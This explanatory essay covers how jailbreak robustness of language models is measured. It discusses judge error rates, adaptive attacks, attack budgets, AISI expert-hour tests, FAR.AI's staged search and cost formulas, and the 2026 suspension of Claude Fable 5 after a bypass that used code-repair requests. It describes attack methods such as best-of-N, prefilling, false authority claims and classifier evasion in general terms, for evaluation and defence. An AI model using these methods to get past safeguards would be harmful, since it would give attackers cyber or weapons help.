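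Readers can't use the same formula with the judge's published error rates to correct the MLCommons scores. Maple and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 859 answers and found that it missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. A judge with those error rates would call at least 37.9% of any model's answers unsafe, but the benchmark reported 18.65%. The labelled answers were probably harder to judge than the rest, so the judge's true error rates on the benchmark are unknown.

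More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successes, and its errors are independent, a hundred harmless answers have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers and found that false successes inflate the scores of popular attacks. The effect was especially strong for "best-of-N", which sends up to 10,000 random variations of a request.

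The paper also reports that automated judges do only slightly better than a coin flip. This result applies only to answers that another automated judge had already called harmful, because the team labelled only those and left out the many plain refusals, which judges seldom get wrong.

Those refusals can make an unreliable judge look accurate. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) describes a small judge that agreed with a much stronger one on nearly four-fifths of answers but reported less than a twentieth as many successful jailbreaks. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) found that three small general-purpose models missed between 35% and 94% of harmful answers. HarmBench's purpose-built classifier missed fewer than 3%, although about one in six of the answers it labeled harmful were not. The HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges also did well in *An Empirical Measurement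 of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026). A success rate from a purpose-built judge is therefore more trustworthy than one from a small general-purpose model, at least for answers like those in the judge's validation set.

### Defences with scores near zero

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of whose designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The most resistant of the four filters they tested still failed 71% of the time. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely fooled the scoring, so the defences would have failed even with better judges.

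Only two of the 12 defences were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, and most of the others dealt with prompt injection. On HarmBench requests, adaptive attacks succeeded 98% of the time against one of the two and 100% against the other. On a selection of the defences, human participants in a contest with more than 500 entrants collectively beat all the scenarios, while an automated search beat 69% of them.

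This repeats what happened with image classifiers, where new defences kept failing once someone designed an attack for them. Designers had tested their language-model defences on old jailbreaks or with generic attacks on a small budget, and some had also trained the defences on known attacks. The low attack success rates showed that the defences stopped those attacks, but were of almost no use for predicting how well they would stop new ones.

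Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how much was necessary. They think a defence should not count as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it within a day. But they accept that filters can block unsophisticated attackers. A published attack success rate near zero may fairly predict how often people succeed by pasting in old jailbreaks, and those people could be most of the attackers. The results don't show how many attackers would put in more work than that.

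### Adding a budget

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure an attacker's effort in arithmetic operations. A model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) needs about 2NL operations to process L tokens, which are short pieces of text. They add up the operations for the target model, any model that helps write the attack, the calculation of gradients and the judge. This puts very different attacks on one scale. Their main metric is the average computing per request at which half of the requests have succeeded:

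$$C_{0.5}=\min_{\lambda}\{\bar C(\lambda):\hat R(\lambda)\ge 0.5\}$$

where λ is the number of attempts, C̄(λ) is the average computing used by then, and R̂(λ) is the share of requests that have succeeded. A second metric, average efficiency, describes how much success the attacker gains per operation.

Larger models were much harder to break with a gradient-based attack, but only modestly harder to break with ready-made templates. Between the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, C₀.₅ rose 20-fold for the gradient-based attack and 2.8-fold for the templates. Later training could also undo earlier gains in robustness. Within ten attempts, templates succeeded against Tulu 3 on 50% of requests after its first round of instruction training and on 90% after its last round.

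Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a version that had received extra safety training. Computing is in trillions of operations:

| Attack | Success in 10 attempts, ordinary | Success in 10 attempts, safety-trained | C₀.₅, ordinary | C₀.₅, safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 36% | 67% | never reached | 189.0 |
| Rewriting by another model | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
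| Ready-made templates | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |

The extra safety training made the model more robust to attacks in ordinary language but more vulnerable to the gradient-based attack. Against rewriting attacks, the safety-trained model was less robust than the ordinary model when the attacker had little compute, but more robust when the attacker had more.

All of these budgets are small. The gradient-based runs took between three and ten hours on one graphics processor to attack 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request. Athalye and colleagues' objection to limits on an attacker's computing applies here too, because a 20-fold increase in computing will not deter anyone if the total is still a few minutes.

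He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, object to counting operations for a different reason. Outsiders don't know how many operations a closed model uses, and an attacker's scarcest resource may be access, because companies limit the number of requests and suspend accounts that send harmful ones. He and colleagues therefore give every attack the same number of calls to the target and report ASR(B) for each budget B. They also report the average number of target calls:

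$$\mathrm{ATC}_B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i(B)$$

where cᵢ(B) is the number of the first successful call for request i, or B if none succeeds. If B is 100 and three requests succeed on the second call, on the tenth and never, the average is (2 + 10 + 100)/3, or about 37.

One study tested 11 attacks on five models, using 200 HarmBench requests and up to 100 calls per request. Best-of-N, which needs no helper model, succeeded on 81.3% of requests on average, more than six of the seven attacks that use another language model to write prompts. The seventh succeeded on 98.7% and needed only 3.9 calls to the target model on average, but it made many more calls to its helper model.

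The ranking of attacks changed with the number of calls. Against Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, an automated search, succeeded on 60.5% of requests with five calls, while best-of-N succeeded on 43.5%. With 100 calls, best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. Some of that lead may not be real, because a single automated judge scored every answer, and Schwinn and colleagues found that a judge's false positives inflate best-of-N's success rate the most.

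The models' ranking by vulnerability depended on the attack. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was the most vulnerable of the five to one set of templates, which worked on 96.0% of requests, but the least vulnerable to best-of-N, which worked on 54.5%. A tester could not predict which of these models would be most vulnerable without knowing which attack people would use.

The number of calls or operations in an attack is hard to convert into the hours or dollars an attacker would spend. Call counts leave out the attacker's own work, and operation counts leave out the risk of losing an account.

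### Forecasting harmful answers at scale

The problem of scale remains even with a fair budget. Jones and colleagues address it by extrapolating from small test sets. They begin with a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it contains the harmful content. A query that the model nearly always refuses may still have a probability of one in 10,000.

Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the forecast concerns only those. Let Q(n) be the probability that just one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, it roughly follows

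$$-\ln\big(-\ln Q(n)\big)=u+v\ln n$$

where u and v are constants. They estimate both by fitting a straight line to the ten highest probabilities in the test set, then extend the line to larger n.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a success probability above 0.0001 and one in 1,000 has a success probability above 0.001. As n rises from 100 to 1,000, −ln Q falls from 9.21 to 6.91, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by three-quarters. Two more tenfold increases, to n = 100,000, bring it to 3.89. The worst query among 100,000 should therefore work about 2% of the time, 20 times as often as the worst one in the test.

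Jones and colleagues used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. On a logarithmic scale, the average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler statistical method. However, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very large misses probably accounts for much of the average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. This difference is important because a low forecast gives false reassurance.

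They also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment would be harmful. Their forecasts from 1,000 test queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average. To save computing, they measured only the probability of one particular harmful sentence in most experiments, ignoring other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled complete answers and looked for a keyword. They correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would work more than half the time.

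These "deployments" were simulations, in which an AI model wrote all the queries. The benchmark studies by Maple, He, Ehghaghi and their colleagues don't cover real use either, since they compare models and attacks with one another, not with records of misuse. Complete records of misuse can't exist for the eight models in the MLCommons test, because anyone can download a copy and run it in private. A company that offers a closed model through its own servers could compare test results with misuse, because it can test the model and also see users' queries and the model's answers.

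## Measuring safeguards by the hours or dollars needed to break them

Two organisations directly measure the effort needed to get past a model's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body founded in 2023, reports the hours its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, estimates the dollar cost of an automated search for one. Both measure the budget a successful attack needs, rather than how well attacks do within a fixed budget.

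### Expert hours

The Institute's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, works with AI companies to test their models. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) describes four of the Institute's experts asking a chatbot for help with a biological weapon. When the chatbot refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied.

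UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert using a public vulnerability needed 10 minutes to get the earlier model to answer requests about biological misuse. The later model took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The UK government called this a roughly 40-fold improvement.

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives two more comparisons. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, calls time to attack a rough metric.

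| What the Institute compared | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two models six months apart, biological requests | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different companies, biological requests | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Other harmful requests and biological requests, same model | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |

The last row explains why users can post harmful answers from a new model on the same day a company reports strong safeguards for it. Companies concentrate their defences on a few kinds of request. Davies credits this investment for the progress, since greater capability alone has not made models much harder to jailbreak.

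The Institute's 2026 results mostly concern requests for help with cyberattacks. According to OpenAI, the Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, and the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration error kept the Institute from checking the final version.

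The Institute tested the next model, GPT-5.6, and found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one before launch, but the Institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

### What the hours leave out

The 40-fold figure depends on very little data. If each time comes from a single search, and the expert has the same chance of succeeding in every hour of work, two equally robust models would differ by a factor of 42 or more about 5% of the time. On these assumptions, the later model was probably harder to break, but the 95% range for the true ratio runs from just over 1 to about 1,600. The assumptions fit the earlier model badly, because the 10 minutes recorded for it was the time needed to apply a known attack, not to discover one.

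The testers also know more than a criminal would. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let the Institute read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, see the exact wording of its policy, and watch in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt. In earlier tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI also switched off selected protections and supplied versions of its models with some guardrails removed. An outsider of equal skill would probably need longer. UK AISI expects a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop an attack like the one on the later model.

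However, many people can search for a jailbreak at once. If one person needs seven hours on average and the chance of success is constant over time, 100 equally skilled people working independently will find the first jailbreak in about four minutes on average, which is still seven hours of combined work. A popular model may therefore fail soon after release even if breaking it takes a lot of effort.

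Davies says that his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders improve, so seven hours of expert work in 2026 may mean a stronger defence than seven hours in 2025. Automation complicates the comparison further. Since those 2025 measurements, an automated search technique that UK AISI introduced in February 2026 has beaten strong safeguards.

### FAR.AI's staged search

FAR.AI's test needs much less expert judgement. For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026, the researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. They adapted most of these because companies tend to block wording that has circulated widely. Twenty-three of the techniques can carry a harmful request on their own, and the other 44 strengthen an attack, disguise its text or follow up on the model's first answer.

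The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. FAR.AI drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from the same techniques. The targets were 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. In each domain, half the goals were technical requests with little innocent use, and the other half stated a harmful purpose more openly.

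Trying all 1,500 combinations on every goal against four models would take 2.16 million attempts. FAR.AI therefore screened them in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

| Stage | Goals tried in the domain | Successes needed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 (50%) |
| 2 | 24 others | 12 (50%) |
| 3 | all 72 | 54 (75%) |

A combination that passes the third stage counts as a universal jailbreak. The first stage takes only 240,000 attempts, and its low pass mark of four successes out of eight rarely discards a good jailbreak. A jailbreak that works on 75% of goals has a 97% chance of passing, compared with 19% for one that works on 30% of goals and 0.5% for one that works on 10%.

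| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among the expert's 500 | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over about $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over about $14,200 |

These totals count a jailbreak if it was universal in at least one domain. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost for Grok's cyber domain at only $24. It also describes the $58 attack as effective in every domain tested, but the technical results contradict this. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biological requests on any of the four models. Each company's system blocked at least 80% of the plain biological requests before the model began to answer.

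FAR.AI turned the test into a proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under version 1.0, no known or easily found jailbreak of the listed kinds should reliably make a model give useful help in these five domains. FAR.AI says that passing does not make a model secure, but that failing shows the developer has left out protections its competitors already use. This is a sensible way to use a limited set of attacks, because a failure is still informative.

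### From attempts to dollars

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing its spending on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. By that calculation, the random search cost about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and 63 minor variations of a single idea are less useful than 63 different ones. The *AI Security Leaderboard* therefore includes a second estimate, for an attacker who tries combinations one at a time and stops at the first reliable one.

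Let c̄ be the average price of one attempt, based on what the company charges for its model. The attacker gives each combination K₁ = 8 screening attempts. A combination that works on at least half of them gets a full test of K = 103 attempts, including the first eight. If a share s̄ of combinations passes the screen, the average number of attempts per combination is K₁ + s̄(K − K₁).

The attacker also needs to know how many combinations to try. Let wᵥ be the chance that combination v passes both tests. In a pool of N combinations, the expected number of passes is the sum of these chances, so the attacker has to try about N/Σwᵥ combinations to find one. Multiplying the price, the attempts and the combinations gives

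$$\text{Cost}=\bar c\,\big[K_1+\bar s\,(K-K_1)\big]\,\frac{N}{\sum_v w_v}\,D$$

where D is a correction for near-duplicates. It equals 1 if the successful combinations share no techniques beyond those common to the whole pool, and grows as they overlap.

FAR.AI's full test needs 103 attempts to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. The weaker jailbreak then passes the test 5% of the time and the stronger one 80%.

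Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 5% of combinations pass the screen, a pool of 1,000 contains 20 expected passes, and D is 2. Each combination takes 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts on average, and the attacker has to try 1,000 / 20 = 50 combinations before correcting by D. The total cost is 0.05 × 12.75 × 50 × 2, or about $64. Skipping the screen and giving every combination all 103 attempts would cost about $515.

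FAR.AI's estimates show a similar saving. Outside biology, the cost for Grok ranges by domain from $102 to $206 with screening and from $719 to $954 without it. For Gemini, the cost ranges from $307 to $581 with screening and from about $1,900 to $6,200 without it.

The estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. They leave out the attacker's labour and the cost of replacing banned accounts. FAR.AI presents the dollar figures as a measure of how hard a jailbreak is to find, not as a market price.

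### When the search finds nothing

If no combination works, Σwᵥ is close to zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. FAR.AI instead calculates how common universal jailbreaks could be without the search finding any. If a share p of combinations works, the chance that N random ones all fail is about e^(−Np). Setting this to 5% gives

$$Np=-\ln 0.05\approx 3$$

After 1,000 failures, FAR.AI can be 95% confident that fewer than about three combinations in 1,000 work. An attacker would have to try at least 333 on average, and the cost of those attempts is the lower bound of about $14,200.

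FAR.AI describes this as the least an attacker would have to spend if a universal jailbreak exists, but it is a lower bound on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could spend less. If exactly three combinations in 1,000 worked, someone who tried 100 combinations would have a 26% chance of finding one that worked, and would spend at most about $4,300 at the same cost per combination. The bound also covers only combinations of these 67 techniques, and a new kind of attack could be much cheaper.

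The $14,200 figure looks too high for an attacker who screens. FAR.AI gives the same figure with and without screening, but by its own formula, screening saves the most when almost nothing passes, because each combination then takes 8 attempts instead of 103. If $14,200 is right without screening, the bound with screening should be about $1,100. FAR.AI also gives $14,200 for all 12 model-domain pairs in which it found nothing, although the formula uses each model's own prices.

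FAR.AI's claim that costs vary "over a hundredfold" has a related problem, because it compares a bound from the formula with an average that doesn't use it. Applying the formula to both gives Grok a median cost of $164 across the five domains, so the gap is about 87-fold with the published bound and sevenfold with the lower one. The order of the models is more reliable than the size of the gap, since Grok was always the cheapest to jailbreak, followed by Gemini, when FAR.AI varied the formula's assumptions.

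### Random search and an expert's choices

Against Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. Testing random combinations therefore greatly underestimates how easily a skilled person could break these two models.

Both methods nevertheless found the same weak points. FAR.AI took the ten pairs formed by the two models and five domains, and ranked them by average success rate, once for the random combinations and once for the expert's. Spearman's rank correlation compares two such rankings:

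$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of pairs and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of pair i. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. The result was 0.93, so a typical pair moved by about one place.

This is useful evidence that a cheap, undirected test can find the domains an expert would exploit. A developer with little money could use one to decide where to send human testers. But the two searches were not independent. They used the same techniques, goals and judge, and both spread their attacks evenly over the 23 core techniques. Some of the correlation may also reflect the overall difference between Grok and Gemini, or how well both models resisted biological requests. The evidence would be stronger if the expert had been free to invent new attacks.

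The correlation also leaves out Claude and GPT, since neither search found anything on them to compare.

### Jailbreaks the judge missed

Three automated evaluators scored every answer for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as successful only when all three agreed. The researchers compared these verdicts with human labels on 600 answers. Together, the evaluators wrongly counted 2.3% of harmless answers as successes and missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks, so most of their mistakes made the models look safer than they were.

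Missed jailbreaks matter more when there is a pass mark. If the judge's error rates were the same for every attack, the formula for a judge's mistakes that Chouldechova and colleagues use would give a measured success rate of

$$0.764\,\alpha+0.023\,(1-\alpha)$$

for a jailbreak with a true success rate of α. To score 75%, it would have to work on about 98% of goals. In biology, where the judge missed a third of true jailbreaks and wrongly counted none, even a perfect jailbreak would score only about 67%.

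The error rates can't be that uniform, because 10 of the expert's combinations passed the 75% mark for biological requests on Grok 4.3, an earlier model. The strongest jailbreaks probably produce clearer answers, which are easier for the judge to recognise. Still, FAR.AI's search has probably missed some universal jailbreaks, and the zeros for biology are the most doubtful results.

FAR.AI argues that the judge's errors don't affect the comparison between models, and the judge did miss similar shares of jailbreaks on Gemini (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%). For the better-defended models, the miss rate is unknown. The researchers labelled 100 answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but their final labels included no jailbreaks from which to calculate it. They had initially counted five of the GPT-5.5 answers as jailbreaks, all of which the judge had missed, but reclassified them as harmless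 after a second, blind review. They reviewed only the answers on which the judge and the labellers disagreed, which tends to make the judge look more accurate.

### Where the two tests disagree

The Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks on both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, while FAR.AI, using 1,500 combinations, found none on either model.

The tests differed in ways that could explain this. The Institute's experts had inside information and could develop new attacks as they learned how the system reacted. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because searching against a live target takes too many resources to repeat across many combinations and goals. The two groups also tested different versions, because OpenAI had worked to block the Institute's known jailbreaks on GPT-5.6 before FAR.AI tested it.

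The New York Times reports that most of the Institute's staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. At that salary and 1,800 working hours a year, the six hours spent on GPT-5.5 would cost about $650. This rough estimate leaves out computing, the staff's years of training and the value of OpenAI's help, but it is far below FAR.AI's bound of $14,200. That bound therefore can't be taken as the price of the cheapest attack on a well-defended model.

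OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, equivalent to running one graphics processor for about 80 years, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks on GPT-5.6. Experts with the right information could still find other universal jailbreaks in hours.

Refusal rates are also an incomplete measure of how hard a system is to break. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 tries on average to get past Astra's refusals and between two and three to get past Sol's. But FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on Sol, which OpenAI surrounds with separate classifiers and monitors. Testing only the model's refusals would miss most of that protection.

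There are other reasons not to read FAR.AI's zeros as proof of safety. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, and this jailbreak may be one of the Institute's. Claude Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026 over an alleged bypass, weeks before FAR.AI tested it.

FAR.AI's low prices for Grok and Gemini are more informative than its zeros for the other two models. The prices show that someone with ordinary techniques and a small budget can succeed, and that person can choose whichever sufficiently capable model is easiest to break. But the prices don't predict how often people will try. FAR.AI lists cases in which people used AI models to help plan bombings and cyberattacks, but it doesn't say whether those people needed a jailbreak.

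### A known jailbreak on a new model

The time needed to find a jailbreak matters less once somebody has published it. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. It refused every plain request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or terrorism. The FAR.AI researchers then tried three attacks through the company's own service:

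| Attack | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model | about 15 minutes | 100% |
| False claim of special authority | about 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Misleading text inserted at the start of the model's answer | about 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The public jailbreak worked without changes, so DeepSeek had not fixed a weakness already known from its previous model. A test using only plain requests would have given the model a perfect score. Like the Institute's 10-minute result, the 15 minutes measures how long it takes to reuse an attack, which may have taken much longer to write.

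The developer of a closed model can block a published jailbreak, but DeepSeek can't change copies that people have already downloaded. UK AISI adds that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its training to refuse and switch off any separate monitors. Jailbreaking such a model therefore costs at most as much as removing its refusals and running it.

### Whether a jailbroken model keeps its abilities

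A jailbreak is less dangerous if it makes the model worse at the task. Nikolić and colleagues called this loss the "jailbreak tax" in 2025. The *AI Security Leaderboard* cites newer work by Zhu and colleagues that found the tax disappears as models become more capable. In its own test, FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific, relevant and complete enough to be useful, but not whether they were accurate.

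OpenAI used CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, to measure how much ability a model loses when it is jailbroken. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak itself had almost no effect on the model's ability.

Blocking had a large effect. With the safeguards on, the model using the same jailbreak solved 10% of the tasks in early testing, and none after OpenAI added further protections. One reason may be that a CyberGym task can take hundreds of steps, and each gives the safeguards another chance to intervene. If each step had an independent 99% chance of getting past the safeguards, a 200-step task would get through only 13% of the time. The same arithmetic makes it hard to hide a traffic sign from a car for its whole approach.

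FAR.AI's test used only chat, with at most a few scripted follow-up messages, so it may overstate how useful a jailbreak would be for a long cyberattack. But the Institute found jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 that worked on long agent tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them, apparently without reducing the model's abilities.

Similar evidence exists for other kinds of request. Struppek and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding when jailbroken. UK AISI reports that models jailbroken with its universal jailbreaks give forbidden information almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards.

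Even accurate answers may be of little use to someone who can't act on them, and the Institute warns that its jailbreak times don't account for this. In one of its experiments, people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure for recovering a virus if they used a frontier model instead of the internet alone. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, 54% of the other group would have. The experiment measured the effect of access to a model, not of a jailbreak, and writing a procedure is easier than carrying it out. But in other studies by the Institute, novices with access to a language model completed difficult laboratory tasks.

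## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government restricted access to it because researchers at Amazon had found a way around its safeguards. The public could not use it again until 1 July. Before the release, testers had spent more than a thousand hours attacking safeguards of this kind without finding a universal jailbreak. The Amazon researchers' bypass worked on only one kind of task, so it did not contradict that result.

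### What the testers looked for

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same network with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend important software. In the public version, a probe monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes suspicious conversations to a separate AI classifier, which helps determine whether to block them. If these safeguards block a request about hacking, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead.

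In Anthropic's tests on known flaws in the Firefox browser, the model without safeguards wrote a working exploit (code that uses a flaw to take control of a program) in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, distinguishes two kinds of jailbreak. A task-specific jailbreak gets the model to complete one cyber task, while a universal one unblocks most or all of them. The test tasks included exploiting vulnerabilities, writing ransomware and taking over a target system. Anthropic chose tasks that its earlier models could usually complete, so that a failed attack would be due to the safeguards and not to the model's lack of ability. It expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be unbreakable.

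| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | about 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | 2 task-specific jailbreaks, none universal |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | no jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | up to 400 turns per run | completed 5% of tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | five days adapting one attack, about five on another | a Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
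| UK AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | a few hours, then about two days | answers to single harmful questions, then parts of longer attacks |

Contestants in the public bounty spent the 1,000 hours in the first row attacking Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. Anthropic had fitted Opus 4.8 with the same classifier as Fable 5 and a similar probe. Unlike a real attacker, the contestants couldn't automate their attacks through Anthropic's programming interface or go back a step after a block. If every hour had the same chance of success, FAR.AI's method for failed searches would give a lower bound of about 333 hours on the average time to find a universal jailbreak, with 95% confidence. That bound applies only to people like these contestants, working under the same restrictions.

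UK AISI's experts found a jailbreak that worked on single questions within a few hours. Another partner, which Anthropic does not name, tried 30 public jailbreaks on single requests and got no harmful answers. A test that used only those static attacks would have given the safeguards a perfect score.

Whether the Institute's jailbreak was universal depends on the definition. It drew answers in areas such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but after about two more days it still could not reliably get the model to complete a long agent task. A tester who scored single answers, as FAR.AI does, might have called it universal. The Institute was still improving the attack when Anthropic released the model. The Institute also warned that its times did not show how robust Fable 5 was compared with other models, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks in a short testing period.

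### From release to suspension

Shortly after the launch, a hacker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator made the first public claim of a jailbreak, posting screenshots in which Fable 5 appeared to give useful information on hacking, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply that coaxing the model past a refusal does not switch off the separate classifiers. The company also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only public information, but outsiders can't settle the dispute from screenshots.

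Amazon's finding had much larger consequences. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met White House officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, shortly after the researchers got past the safeguards. The officials reportedly decided to cut off access, and President Trump approved.

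According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June. The directive barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the US had never before used export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

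On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier.

### A narrow bypass

Much of what outsiders know about the bypass comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and has read the researchers' report. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), she says the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

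A model has to find a flaw before repairing it, so an attacker could use a repair request to locate weaknesses, as Fortune (2026) explains. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The testers had asked whether a single method could unlock most kinds of cyberattack. The Amazon researchers' method unlocked one kind of work, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it would have produced ransomware, so both results can be correct. The testers had already found narrow jailbreaks, and Anthropic had said at launch that others would follow. The tests therefore predicted the kind of failure fairly well.

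They were less useful for predicting how it would happen. The test tasks Anthropic describes are all attacks, so a tester working through them would have had no particular reason to check what the model revealed when someone asked for a repair.

### How much the bypass gave an attacker

Anthropic checked whether weaker models could do the same work and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. If that is right, the capability gain was close to zero. Moussouris took a similar view, telling The Atlantic, in a passage Willison reproduces, that this was "the model working as intended" for defence.

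The administration gave a different account. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* summarises a post by David Sacks, a White House AI adviser. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. An official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because they had not reached Mythos's level of capability. According to CyberScoop, officials also reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. The government reportedly suspected that a China-linked group had already used the bypass, but nobody has explained the basis for that suspicion.

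Anthropic and the government were partly judging different things. Anthropic measured what this bypass had produced, while officials worried about what the underlying model could do for someone who got further. The comparison with weaker models addresses only what the bypass produced. The Firefox results show why the officials' worry was reasonable, since a complete bypass would have given the public a model far better at writing exploits than Opus 4.8. But by Moussouris's description, the Amazon researchers didn't reach those abilities. On the published evidence, Anthropic has the better case about this bypass.

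But that evidence comes largely from Anthropic. The company ran the comparison with weaker models itself, and the Amazon report that others would need to repeat it doesn't appear to be public. The Register's *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt* reports that Moussouris says she was the only outside expert to read the report. She got it from Anthropic, though she says the company isn't paying her. Amazon helped Anthropic review the evidence but doesn't appear to have published its own view of how serious the bypass was.

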